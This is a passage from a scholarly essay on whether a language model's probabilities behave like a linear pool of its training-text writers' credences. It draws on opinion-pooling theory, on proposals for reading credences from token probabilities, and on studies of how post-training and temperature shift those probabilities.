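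Pettigrew gives a small example of the problem. Exactly one of three possibilities, X, Y and Z, is true. One person's credences in them are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Another has a credence of 0.2 in X and 0.6 in Y and has given none for Z. If we average the available credences in each possibility, we get 0.15 for X, 0.5 for Y and 0.5 for Z, which sum to 1.15. The averages are incoherent even though both people are coherent, because those for X and Y include both people and the one for Z includes only the first.

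A language model can reproduce this incoherence. Suppose the two people write equally often about X and Y, only the first ever writes about Z, and both answer in proportion to their credence, which avoids the earlier difficulty. After the questions "Is it X?", "Is it Y?" and "Is it Z?", a perfectly trained model gives "yes" probabilities of 0.15, 0.5 and 0.5. The probabilities of "yes" and "no" still sum to 1 after each question, but the questions are different contexts, each with its own set of writers.

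In Pettigrew's example, someone with 0.2 in X and 0.6 in Y can coherently have only 0.2 in Z, and filling that in before averaging gives 0.15, 0.5 and 0.35, which sum to 1. Often more is missing, as when one person has said only that X has a probability of 0.8 and another only that Y does. There are then many coherent ways to fill in the rest. Pettigrew proposes choosing the least opinionated one for each person, which splits the remaining 0.2 evenly between the other two options. The two people then have 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, and their linear pool is 0.45, 0.45, 0.1. He defends this for cases where the pooled opinion is to count as the group's own, such as a textbook's account of what epidemiologists think, because an author shouldn't ascribe to colleagues views that they haven't formed.

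Training includes no such step. The penalty applies only to tokens that somebody wrote, so a person's unwritten opinion about Z has no effect. The sea-level forecasts show another difference between averaging tokens and averaging credences. After "By 2100 the sea will rise by", one scientist writes "at least 60 cm" and the other writes "between 80 and 100 cm". The model has to divide probability between the tokens "at" and "between", although a rise of 90 cm would make both forecasts true. If each token gets 0.5, it does not follow that anyone gives either forecast a probability of 0.5.

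### From token probabilities to a credence

Keeling and Street object that probabilities attach to tokens, while credences attach to propositions. Their objection is about the model's own credences rather than the writers'. Answering it would require a rule for getting from token probabilities to credences, which they call a bridge principle. They reject three such principles.

The simple principle takes the probability of the token "Yes" as the credence, and the additive principle also counts the tokens that mean the same. The normalised principle divides this sum by the total for all the tokens that mean "Yes" or "No", so that irrelevant tokens don't affect the result. Suppose that, of the 100 writers in the two camps, 40 believers write "yes" and 30 write "absolutely", while another 100 writers ignore the question and write something unrelated, such as "triangle" or "Basingstoke" (Keeling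 and Street's examples). Over all 200 texts, the simple principle gives 0.20 and the additive principle 0.35. The normalised principle gives 0.70, which is the believers' share among those who answered.

Even the normalised principle fails on hedges such as "probably", which it leaves out just as it leaves out "triangle", although hedges do express an attitude to the claim. Keeling and Street also object that a model can give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", which ask about the same proposition, and that nothing singles out one wording as the right one. Averaging over writers may explain some of these differences, because the two wordings occur in different texts, and people who write "Is it true that" are perhaps more often about to correct a rumour.

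The other two groups in the table avoid these difficulties because their members answer one question in one wording and write only "yes" or "no". All three bridge principles therefore give the same numbers, 1.0 for the group where everyone is fairly sure and 0.6 for the lukewarm majority, but the average credences are 0.7 and 0.35. So Keeling and Street's objections are sound, but they do not explain the gap between writing and belief, which remains even when all of them are met.

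No rule can recover the writers' average credence from these probabilities alone. If all 100 writers had a credence of 0.9 instead of 0.7, they would write the same texts, and a model would learn the same probabilities from them. Any rule applied to those probabilities would give the same answer in both cases, so it would be wrong in at least one. This does not rule out that a model has a credence of its own, which Keeling and Street consider plausible but unproven.

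### Reading credence from the probability of "yes"

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend a formula that is almost the normalised principle. They call it the Minimal Assent Connection. The prompt is "Is it the case that $p$?", where $p$ is the claim. They add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, including longer ones such as "I couldn't agree more", to get $as(p)$, and the probabilities of all the ways of dissenting to get $ds(p)$. The model's credence is then

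$$cr(p)=\frac{as(p)}{as(p)+ds(p)}.$$

As a practical shortcut, they suggest counting only "yes" and "no". If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.56, "no" 0.14 and everything else 0.30, its credence is 0.56 / 0.70, or 0.8.

Hofweber and colleagues have an answer to the objection about hedges. They split "I am quite sure that $p$" into an assertion of $p$, which counts as assent, and a comment on the speaker's state, which does not. They do this because a model that writes "I am certain that $p$" ought to have a high credence in $p$, and researchers should be able to check whether it does. If such phrases helped to define the credence, the check would be partly circular.

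This is a good reason for leaving hedges out of the definition, but the definition works badly when a model mostly hedges. If a model gives "probably not" a probability of 0.80, "yes" 0.15 and "no" 0.05, the formula assigns it a credence of 0.75 in the claim, even though its most likely answer is "probably not". If the writers who are fairly sure all wrote "probably", both sums would be zero and the formula would be undefined. A real model would give "yes" and "no" some small probability, so its credence would depend on a few stray answers. The objection about rewording also stands, since the formula uses one wording of the question and another might give a different result.

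For the three groups in the table, the formula gives 0.70, 1.00 and 0.60. Like the bridge principles, it matches the writers' average credence only in the two camps. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that they never meant to measure the writers' credence, and that a base model of this kind has no beliefs anyway. They argue that a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. Falsely believing that you are the head chef of a French restaurant is a mistake, but imagining it is not. The internal states of a base model serve to predict text, so they are defective only if they predict it badly. Even a model that contained an accurate picture of the world would not thereby have beliefs, because a false picture that predicted the text better would serve that purpose better.

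On this view, the 1.0 that the formula returns when everyone is fairly sure isn't a belief, so it can't be an overconfident one. Hofweber and colleagues think a model may acquire beliefs if developers train it further for truthfulness, for example by rewarding true answers, or select its training text for being true. Training it on text that merely happens to be true would not be enough.

Hofweber and colleagues' definition likewise does not require the credences in a claim and its denial to sum to 1. If the training text contains enough contradictions, a base model may give both more than one half, and they see nothing irrational in that, since its task was to learn the text. A model that aims at truth should avoid it. They also limit the formula to what they call revealed belief, the belief shown in a model's answers. For a model that can lie, the formula would give the credence the model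 displays, regardless of what it believes. Lying by human writers breaks the link between $h_w$ and $b_w$ in the same way.

### Asking for a number

Juster and Manski both concluded that surveys should ask people for probabilities instead of a yes or a no. If people report honestly, the average of those probabilities is their average credence. Juster mentions that Census Bureau interviewers who had used both kinds of survey found that respondents had less trouble with the probabilities. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models, treating a probability that a model prints as text as "a separate observable channel" from the token probabilities that researchers group and normalise.

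If the lukewarm majority had written numbers, the texts would contain "55%" 60 times and "5%" 40 times. The replies of a model that learned from these texts would average 35%, which is the writers' average credence, but any single reply would be 55% or 5%. Keeling and Street similarly argue against relying on one reported figure, because a model draws it at random and it may not be the figure that best represents the model's credence. Many draws that cluster around 95% would be better evidence of that credence.

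*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's underlying belief about an event from many of its responses, then tests how well a single stated probability summarizes that belief. For the best models, the single answer gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the full inference. For weak models it was a much poorer summary, and their underlying beliefs were also much less coherently related to what they did. If each reply from the best models came from a different writer in a divided group, one reply should be a much worse guide to the others.

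## Is a trained assistant's probability still an average over writers?

The probabilities of the assistants most people use are, at best, loose averages over writers. A base model learns to match how often people write each continuation. Post-training then moves the model's probabilities away from those frequencies and towards a different target, and changing the temperature moves them again.

### Matching text, giving answers and estimating chances

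In a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, Wagner and Abend separate three tasks that a probability can serve: matching text, giving the best answer, and estimating how likely something is in the world. Suppose the best available guess at an obscure economist's birth date has a 30% chance of being right. A program that matches text should give that date a probability equal to the share of texts that state it. A program that has to be right as often as possible should give it 1, and a program that estimates whether the date is correct should give it 0.3.

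Researchers often find that an assistant's token probabilities exceed its rate of correct answers, and conclude that the assistant is overconfident. Wagner and Abend call this a category error. In the example, the probability of 1 shows only that the program always gives its best guess, and it might still answer "30%" if asked how likely the date is to be right. The abstract on the conference's website calls asking the model for a probability the "only theoretically sound method" of getting probabilities of events, but the full paper makes an exception for models with a separately trained probability estimator.

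The tasks can come apart even in a base model, because some of the text it learns from consists of people answering questions. Wagner and Abend write the probability of an answer as an average over ways of answering:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid c)=\sum_f P(f\mid c)\;P(f\text{ gives this answer}).$$

Here $f$ is a rule that turns a writer's beliefs into an answer, such as "name the likelier side". Suppose 80% of the people who predict a toss of the coin that lands heads 60% of the time always name the likelier side, and the other 20% guess heads 60% of the time. The probability of "heads" is then $0.8\times1+0.2\times0.6=0.92$. That is a true average over writers, although each writer's credence in heads is 0.6.

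### How rewards change the shares

Training on demonstrations uses the same penalty as before, $-\log p$, so the argument for the average still applies, but the average is now over whoever wrote the demonstrations. If people on the internet answer "yes" 70% of the time and the answer is "yes" in 95% of the demonstrations, the model's probability moves towards 0.95.

Reward-based training works differently. In its idealised form, it maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one, where developers choose $\beta$. If $p(y)$ is the old probability of a response and $r(y)$ its reward, the best new distribution is

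$$p_{\text{new}}(y)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_z p(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}}.$$

The formula still includes the writers' share, but multiplies it by a factor that depends on the reward. Suppose "yes" starts at 0.7 and earns 1 point more than "no". Its probability rises to 0.86 with $\beta=1$ and to 0.99 with $\beta=0.25$. If "no" earns the extra point instead, the probability of "yes" falls to 0.46 with $\beta=1$, so "no" becomes the more likely answer even though "yes" was the majority answer among the writers.

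Putting new weights on the writers can produce the 0.99 if one camp always answers "yes" and the other always answers "no", since the "yes" camp can be given a weight of 0.99. This doesn't work for writers like A and B, who answer "yes" 90% and 20% of the time, because an average never exceeds its largest member. No weights on A and B can give more than 0.9, so a model at 0.99 answers "yes" more consistently than either of them did.

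Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) add a second explanation, the direction of the divergence, in *SimBench*, a benchmark of how well models reproduce people's answers. Suppose the target is an even split and a model gives "no" a probability of only 0.01. The divergence that base training minimises is then 1.61, and it grows without limit as the probability of "no" approaches zero. Reward-based training minimises the divergence in the other direction, which is 0.64 here and never exceeds 0.69. Base training therefore penalises leaving out an opinion much more heavily. But both divergences are zero when the model matches its target exactly, so the direction matters only for a network that falls short of that, whereas the reward concentrates the probabilities in either case.

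### Evidence from base models and their trained versions

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with versions trained on human feedback. The researchers measured how well each model predicted the next token in nine collections of text, including web pages, scientific papers, Wikipedia and conversations with assistants. The feedback-trained models did consistently worse than their base models, even on the conversations, and the gap remained after both kinds were trained further on each collection. This is a fairly direct test of whether a model's probabilities are still an average over writers, because no distribution predicts people's writing better than that average.

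Li and colleagues also measured how concentrated the probabilities were. When a feedback-trained model continued its own text, its most likely token had an average probability of nearly 0.9. For base models, the figure was well below 0.7 on both their own text and people's. But on text by people, the feedback-trained models spread their probability about as widely as the base models, and slightly more widely by one measure. The trained models therefore behaved more as if their own text identified one very predictable writer, the assistant, than as if feedback had sharpened the distribution everywhere.

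Li and colleagues drew 100 replies to each of 80 prompts, and on average 60% of a feedback-trained model's replies to a prompt shared one identical passage of ten words or word parts. They suggest that such fixed passages make long replies easier to keep coherent, because a system can plan only if it can predict what it will write later. They suspect that any method of turning a text predictor into an agent will make its output less varied in this way, though they tested few models and only one kind of training.

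Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, confirm the loss of variety in newer models and trace it to particular stages of training. They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 15 kinds of task. For each prompt they drew 16 replies and measured how far apart these were in meaning, using a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers. The Think and Instruct models were trained on demonstrations, then with direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply), then with rewards for answers that a program can check. The RL-Zero models skipped the first two stages and were trained from the base model with rewards alone.

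| Model line | Change after demonstrations | Change after preference pairs | Change after rewards | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none given | none given | not split by stage | 93% |

*Changes are in percentage points of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.*

The largest loss of variety came from the demonstrations, before any rewards. Two other language models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, had written all of Think's roughly 2.3 million demonstrations, so one would expect the variety to shrink. Instruct started from Think's first stage and then trained on demonstrations from more sources, which restored some of the variety. The RL-Zero result shows that rewards need not narrow everything, but those models' variety came with lower accuracy. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics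 problems at the first attempt, against 93% for Think.

Some of the lost variety came from mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the narrowing remained on one set of programming tasks, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. On questions about contested values, which have no correct answers, Think lost 78% of the base model's variety.

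The measure cannot show which opinions disappeared, as Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge. It may also overstate the loss, since a single reply can report several opinions. An assistant asked about the shape of the Earth could always reply that most people think it is round and a minority think it is flat. Wagner and Abend prefer this to a model that asserts a flat Earth in a tenth of its replies, and they cite work by Lake, Choi and Durrett suggesting that feedback moves models toward such replies. Each reply then describes the disagreement, and the next-token probabilities no longer reflect it.

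### Comparing answers with opinion surveys

Another kind of study compares a model's probability for each answer with the share of survey respondents who give it. This tests only indirectly whether the probabilities are an average over writers, because the respondents are not the people who wrote the training text.

In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) asked 2,046 people to rate 50 statements each from a set of 4,407, such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up". For each statement, people said whether they agreed and whether they thought most other people would. The researchers asked 35 models the same questions and treated the probability of "yes", at temperature 1, as the share of an imaginary population that would agree.

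They then scored how commonsensical each statement was by combining how close the population came to unanimity with how well its members predicted the majority. Of 22 people, 19 agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country" and 21 thought others would, for a score of 83%. GPT-3.5 gave "yes" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.40 to these two questions, respectively, for a score of 60%. Across all statements, the scores from two random halves of the human sample had a correlation of 0.60. The best models' scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the human scores, compared with 0.33 for GPT-3.5 and only 0.13 for the later GPT-4o. Many models answered with probabilities close to 0 or 1. Nguyen and colleagues think post-training is the likely cause, though they did not establish it.

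Hu and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. SimBench combines 20 sets of survey questions, moral dilemmas and economic choices, with participants from more than 130 countries, and it scores 45 models. The score depends on the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two distributions. If people split 70–30 and a model predicts 90–10, the distance is 0.2. In its simplest form the score is

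$$S=100\left(1-\frac{\text{distance from the model to people}}{\text{distance from an even split to people}}\right),$$

so 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than an even split. The 90–10 prediction scores 0, because an even split is also 0.2 away. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and the best base model scored 15.9. Ten models scored below zero.

Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Where people largely agreed, instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, with a correlation of −0.94, and became a loss at a normalised entropy of about 0.8. Normalised entropy runs from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even split, and on a yes-or-no question 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76–24. Training that favours one best answer would be expected to produce this pattern,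 because a single answer describes a near-unanimous group well and a divided one badly. Even the best models did very badly on questions that measure belief in conspiracy theories, often worse than an even split would.

Hu and colleagues read the token probabilities of base models but asked instruction-tuned models to state percentages, because stated percentages had matched people much better. The difference in scores therefore combines a change in training with a change in method. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stated percentages came closest to the human shares in a benchmark by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, which also tested token probabilities and repeated answers.

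In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) examined why the two methods differ. They asked three post-trained models to answer the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, as a typical member of each of 66 countries and regions. People's answers had an average entropy of 0.77. The models' token probabilities had an entropy of only 0.17 to 0.51, while their stated percentages had an entropy of 0.83 to 0.87, slightly more spread out than people's answers. On 37% of the questions, the answer with the highest token probability differed from the one with the highest stated percentage.

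A model that states 60% for one answer may therefore almost always choose another. Liu and colleagues describe the stated percentages as what a model knows about a group and the token probabilities as what it does. But a close match does not always show knowledge, because nearly even percentages can match a country by accident. OLMo-3.1-32B was trained on almost no Mongolian text. Yet when it was not told to imitate any country, its stated percentages matched Mongolia better than all but one other country, because Mongolian answers happen to be spread almost evenly.

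Liu and colleagues' remedy is a linear pool, a weighted average of a model's token probabilities and its stated percentages. They chose the weight to keep the model's most likely answer at the top. Across six models, this raised the share of questions with a matching top answer from 72% to 96%, while the distance from people's answers rose from 0.29 to 0.34. Because the pool combines two outputs of one model, its weights don't measure how many writers held each opinion.

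### Temperature

Temperature changes a model's probabilities without any further training. Dividing the scores by $T$ before the softmax is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. At $T=0.5$ every probability is squared, so 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09, and rescaling gives about 0.84 and 0.16. At $T=2$, 0.7 and 0.3 become about 0.60 and 0.40. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the more likely answer approaches 1. If every writer answers "yes" 70% of the time, any weighted average over them is also 70%, so 0.84 can't be an average over those writers.

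The output at a low temperature is neither the average of the writers nor the average of more decisive versions of them. At $T=0.5$, A's 0.9 becomes 0.99 and B's 0.2 becomes 0.06, which average to 0.52. The model's output is 0.60, which comes from squaring and rescaling the writers' original average of 0.55.

Low temperatures also favour the side whose writers agree on wording. Suppose 40% of writers answer "yes", 30% "no" and 30% "never". At temperature 1, 60% of the model's replies are denials. At 0.5 the share falls to 53%, and near zero almost all replies are "yes", because neither "no" nor "never" is as common as "yes".

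Anyone who knows the temperature and can see all the probabilities can undo its effect. Taking square roots of 0.84 and 0.16 and rescaling returns 0.70 and 0.30. The effects of post-training are harder to reverse. Raising the temperature of a model that gives "yes" 0.99 will spread its probabilities, but nothing in the model's output shows which temperature would restore the writers' 0.7. Karouzos and colleagues cite research finding that temperature cannot recover the variety lost in training.

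### Where the reading holds

An average over writers is a good description of a base model continuing ordinary text at temperature 1. The description is weakest for contexts that few people have written, where the model has to generalise. It is still reasonable for a model trained further only on demonstrations, if we count the writers as whoever wrote the demonstrations, which may be a few other language models. The writers of the original training text keep some influence where the demonstrations give little guidance.

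After a model is trained on preferences or rewards, an average over writers describes its original probabilities better than its final ones. How far the probabilities move depends on the task. Rewards for correct mathematics may leave a model's answers about politics close to those of its base model, as the RL-Zero results suggest, while feedback on every kind of reply can change all its probabilities. An outsider can measure the shift only if the developer has also released the base model. Without it, a "yes" in 84 of 100 replies could come from writers who split 84–16, from writers who split 70–30 and sampling at a temperature of 0.5, or from a reward that favoured "yes".

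## What does averaging opinions preserve, and what does it lose?

If all the members give an event the same probability, the average gives it that probability too, and an average of coherent opinions is itself coherent. But when all the members think two events are unrelated, the events are usually related under the average, and averaging well-calibrated forecasts produces a badly calibrated one. A base model has the same strengths and faults wherever its probabilities are an average over writers, though some faults in a panel of experts can be useful for predicting text.

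### Two conditions that only averages meet

Suppose a panel wants a fixed rule for combining its members' probabilities, and the rule must meet two conditions. Unanimity requires the panel to adopt any set of probabilities that every member holds. Eventwise independence requires the panel's probability for an event to depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. For example, if a member changes her probabilities about greenhouse gases but not her probability of ice-free Arctic summers, the panel's probability of ice-free Arctic summers stays the same. Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that, with more than two possible worlds, the only rules that meet both conditions are linear pools, which use the same weighted average for every event. Dietrich and List call the result surprising because eventwise independence by itself lets the panel use a different formula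 for each event.

The proof relies on the fact that probabilities add up. Suppose a day can be dry, have light rain or have heavy rain. Let $f(x)$ be the panel's probability of light rain when the members' probabilities for it are the list $x$. Let $g(y)$ be the same for heavy rain, and $h$ for rain of any sort. Each member's probability of rain is the sum of her other two, and so is the panel's, which gives

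$$h(x+y)=f(x)+g(y).$$

If every member gives heavy rain a probability of 0, unanimity makes the panel's figure 0 too, so $h(x)=f(x)$. Likewise, $h(y)=g(y)$. All three formulas are therefore the same, and $f(x+y)=f(x)+f(y)$. So when a member raises her probability by 0.1, the resulting rise in the panel's figure doesn't depend on whether she started at 0.2 or 0.7. Her weight is that rise divided by 0.1. The weights sum to 1 because the panel must be certain of anything that all its members are certain of.

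With only two worlds, one where an event happens and one where it doesn't, rules other than averaging also work. The climate panel could take the median of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, because the medians for "a rise" and "no rise" would always sum to 1. With three worlds, the medians may not sum to 1. If three people each give 0.8 to a different world and 0.1 to the other two, the median for every world is 0.1, and the medians sum to 0.3.

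The theorem assumes that the panel needs a probability for every combination of events, but real panels don't. Dietrich and List (2017) point out in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* that a committee may care about a blizzard and about a rise in interest rates without caring about "a blizzard or a rise in interest rates". Five logically unrelated events already generate more than four billion combinations. Dietrich and List prove that the two conditions still force linear pooling on many shorter lists of events, but not on all. For example, a panel that considers only the blizzard, the rate rise and their negations could use medians and stay coherent. They also find that, on the lists where probabilities must be averaged, similar conditions force a group that pools yes-or-no judgments to copy one member.

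An ideal base model averages its writers' probabilities because of the law of total probability, whether or not anyone wants these conditions to hold. The average still has the useful property of eventwise independence. To find the probability of an affirmative answer, one gets the same result by adding the probabilities of "Yes", "yes" and "absolutely" for each writer and then averaging over writers, or by averaging each token's probability over writers and then adding.

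In a geometric pool, the probability of one outcome can depend on how the other outcomes are divided. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, Rodrigo gives heavy rain a probability of 1/6 and light rain 1/3, Stefan gives them 1/3 and 1/6, and both give a dry day 1/2. If the outcomes are just "rain" and "no rain", the geometric pool gives a dry day 0.5. If heavy and light rain are separate outcomes, it gives a dry day 0.515, although both men still give it 0.5. If a model pooled its writers' probabilities geometrically, its probability for one answer could change just because people had two ways of spelling another.

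### Weights that follow expertise

Dietrich and List show that averaging people's probabilities can give an incoherent result if the weights are chosen separately for each event. They agree that such weights are attractive. A fixed weight for each person seems crude, since a doctor knows more about diseases and an economist knows more about prices.

Suppose exactly one of X, Y and Z is true. One expert knows most about X and gives the three probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The other knows most about Y and gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If the panel uses the first expert's probability for X, the second's for Y and either's for Z, it gets 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, which sum to 1.7. Dividing each by 1.7 gives coherent probabilities of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, but the panel's probability for X then depends on the experts' probabilities for Y, which violates eventwise independence.

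A language model can give some writers more weight on some subjects without causing this problem, because its weights depend on the context but are the same for every possible next token. After "The most likely cause of this rash is", people who write about medicine get most of the weight, both for "eczema" and for "measles". Each writer's probabilities over the vocabulary sum to 1, so their average also sums to 1 when the weights are the same for every token.

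This gives more weight to the people who write such sentences, who may not be the people who know the answer. It also guarantees coherence only within one context. Different questions can draw on different writers, so a model could assign a probability of 0.8 to both X and Y.

### Agreement that two events are unrelated

Suppose two writers agree that events X and Y are independent. The first gives each event a probability of 0.9, and therefore gives 0.81 to both happening. The second gives each event 0.1, and therefore gives 0.01 to both happening. An equal average of their opinions gives each event 0.5 and gives 0.41 to both happening. The average loses the independence the writers agree on, which would require a probability of $0.5\times0.5$, or 0.25, for both happening.

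The gap has a simple formula. If the first writer has weight $w$ and gives the events probabilities $a_1$ and $b_1$, and the second gives them $a_2$ and $b_2$, then

$$P(X\text{ and }Y)-P(X)P(Y)=w(1-w)(a_1-a_2)(b_1-b_2).$$

Suppose two equally weighted writers each treat X and Y as independent, and one gives each claim a probability 0.8 higher than the other does. The averaged probability of X and Y together then exceeds the product of their averaged probabilities by $0.25\times0.8\times0.8=0.16$. In general, the difference is zero only if one writer has all the weight, or the two agree about X or about Y. Elkin and Pettigrew cite a theorem to the same effect.

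Critics of linear pooling object that it can connect two events that every member of a group thinks are unrelated. This seems odd in the official view of a climate panel, for example, and a group that bets on its pooled probabilities may lose money as a result. Dietrich and List reply that geometric pools have the same defect, so it gives no reason to prefer them. They also doubt that a panel should always preserve its members' agreement that two events are unrelated. Two events may happen to be uncorrelated in everyone's probabilities without anyone having a view about what causes what, and Dietrich and List think only the agreements that reflect causes are worth keeping.

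Pettigrew (2016), in *On the accuracy of group credences*, goes further and argues that the average does not override any judgment the members made. His example is a coin whose chance of heads is either 10% or 90%. Someone who thinks the two equally likely has a credence of 0.5 in heads on the second toss, and it rises to 0.82 if the first toss lands heads, because the first toss is evidence about the coin. Her credences in the two tosses are therefore correlated, even though she knows that neither toss influences the other.

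He also describes the opposite case, in which someone knows that one event affects another but has no idea whether the first makes the second more or less likely. The two possibilities may then cancel out in her credences. So a correlation between credences is not a judgment about the world, and an average can introduce one without contradicting the opinions averaged.

The correlation helps a model that writes text, because one answer is evidence about the writer, as it was with A and B. Suppose half the writers use British spelling 90% of the time and the other half use it 10% of the time, and each writer chooses every spelling separately. When a text contains both "colour" and "centre", however they are spelled, the two spellings are both British or both American 82% of the time. A model that treated the two spellings as independent would match them only half the time, and would write "colour"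 with "center" far more often than people do.

The same mechanism misleads anyone who treats the average as an opinion about the world. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist each have opinions about whether polio will be eradicated by 2030 and whether a certain railway will open by then, and neither thinks that one event bears on the other. After a sentence stating that polio will be eradicated, the average gives the optimist more weight, so a sentence predicting that the railway will open becomes more probable. In Pettigrew's example, a head is evidence about the next toss. Here, the sentence about polio is evidence about the writer but little evidence about the railway, because optimists write hopeful sentences whether or not their hopes come true.

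### The error of an average

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, by Neyman and Roughgarden, describes a meteorologist who must give the governor of Florida one number for the chance that a hurricane will hit Miami. She trusts three weather models equally. Their forecasts are 10%, 25% and 70%, and the average is 35%. One way to score a forecast is by its squared error, which is its squared distance from the truth.

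| | Average squared error of the three models | Squared error of the 35% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Storm hits | 0.4875 | 0.4225 |
| Storm misses | 0.1875 | 0.1225 |

The average does better by 0.065 in both cases, and the reason is algebra. If $x$ is 1 or 0 according to the outcome, $p_i$ are the forecasts and $\bar p$ is their weighted average, then

$$\sum_i w_i(p_i-x)^2=(\bar p-x)^2+\sum_i w_i(p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

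The last term measures how much the forecasters disagree. It cannot be negative and does not depend on the outcome, so the squared error of the average never exceeds the average squared error. The best forecaster can still beat the average. If the storm misses, the weather model that gave 10% has a squared error of only 0.01. But nobody knew beforehand which forecaster to trust, and the average is sure to have a lower squared error than the expected squared error of a forecaster picked at random.

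Neyman and Roughgarden prove that if squared error is the right measure, no other single forecast has as large a guaranteed advantage as the equal average. If the score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the best rule is the geometric pool, which they prefer for rare disasters. When a well-informed model gives a hurricane a 0.1% chance and a poorly informed one gives it 20%, the equal average is about 10%, which could trigger an evacuation, while the geometric pool is about 1.6%. They report that linear pools are much more common in practice and often beat more elaborate methods, although geometric pools have often done better in tests.

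The training penalty for language models is also a logarithm, but it leads to a linear average because the writers themselves produce the outcomes. Each next token in training comes from one of the writers, so the best prediction is the frequency with which the writers produce each token, which is the linear average. In the storm example, the weather decides the outcome, and any of the forecasters may be wrong about it.

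### Would the members choose an average?

Pettigrew argues that a group's credences must be a linear pool, or weighted average, of its members' credences. He assumes that more accurate group credences are better and that the members agree on how to measure accuracy. The measure must be one, such as squared error, by which each person expects her own credences to be the most accurate. He also assumes that a group cannot have a given set of credences if there is another set that every member expects to be more accurate. He then uses a theorem that for any set of credences that is not a linear pool, there is a linear pool that every member expects to be more accurate. The theorem also shows that no alternative to a linear pool is one that every member expects to be at least as accurate.

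If three climate scientists, Adila, Benicio and Cleo, have credences of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 that the sea will rise by more than 20 cm between 2016 and 2030, then 0.1 cannot represent their collective opinion, because all three expect 0.2 to be more accurate. Adila expects a squared error of 0.17 from 0.1 and 0.16 from 0.2. Benicio expects 0.33 from 0.1 and 0.28 from 0.2, and Cleo expects 0.41 from 0.1 and 0.34 from 0.2.

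For a single event, this argument rules out only figures outside the members' range. A linear pool can give any number from 0.2 to 0.5, depending on the weights, and Pettigrew says little about which weights to start with. The argument rules out more when there are several events. The geometric pool that gave Rodrigo and Stefan 0.515 for a dry day is not a linear pool with any weights, because both gave a dry day 0.5 and every weighted average of 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.5. Both men expect their simple average to be slightly more accurate than the geometric pool.

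Pettigrew's second premise requires the group to respect its members' agreement only about which of two sets of credences is more accurate. So 0.21 is an acceptable credence for the group even though Adila, Benicio and Cleo all think that 21% is the wrong figure. He thinks this limited requirement makes his case stronger than an earlier one by Sarah Moss, who chose the credences with the lowest expected error after averaging the members' expectations of error. Her method also leads to linear pools, but she assumes from the start that averaging is the way to combine the members' numbers.

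### What the members know between them

Dietrich and List hold that linear pooling is justified as a fair procedure but not as a way to make the best use of the members' evidence, even if more competent members get more weight. It lets a panel treat its questions one at a time, and it prevents anyone from changing the panel's figure for snow by adding hail to the list of questions. But it uses only the members' conclusions and ignores what those conclusions are based on.

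In Dietrich and List's example, every member of a panel says 0.9, each based on private evidence. The linear pool, which averages their probabilities, is also 0.9. But if the members all started from a much lower probability and each found separate evidence strong enough to raise it to 0.9, the combined evidence supports a higher figure. For example, if three members started from 0.5, each one's evidence raised the odds from 1:1 to 9:1, so the combined evidence gives odds of 729:1, a probability of about 0.999. Dietrich and List recommend multiplying probabilities in such cases. If the members share all their evidence, a unanimous 0.9 should stay at 0.9.

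Elkin and Pettigrew mention a similar case about two doctors. One is 97% sure that a dose is right and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% sure. Averaging the two opinions would make her slightly less confident, although her colleague's agreement ought to make her more confident.

Pettigrew accepts that an average can miss what people know between them. He imagines two historians, Jonathan and Josie, working in different archives. A controversial theory is certainly true if each archive holds a particular document. Each historian has found the document in their own archive but thinks the other is unlikely to have succeeded. Both therefore have a low credence in the theory, and any average of their credences is also low, although together they have the proof. Pettigrew distinguishes summarizing people's opinions from summarizing their knowledge, and defends linear pooling for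 the first. To summarize their knowledge, he would have the historians exchange their credences, revise their own, and only then average.

Pettigrew's position is closer to Dietrich and List's than it looks, because Pettigrew's second premise relies on what members expect before they hear from one another, and Dietrich and List object to averaging precisely when members have not heard from one another. Someone who wants to report what a group thinks can follow Pettigrew, but finding out whether the theory is true takes more than the average.

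Some writers of a training text copied one another, and an average counts their single source many times. Others worked separately, and an average does not add up their evidence. If a hundred writers each had independent grounds for being 90% sure that the answer to a question was "yes", and each wrote "yes" with a probability of 0.9, a perfectly trained base model would also assign "yes" a probability of 0.9, even though the texts taken together might justify near-certainty.

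### Calibrated experts and an uncalibrated average

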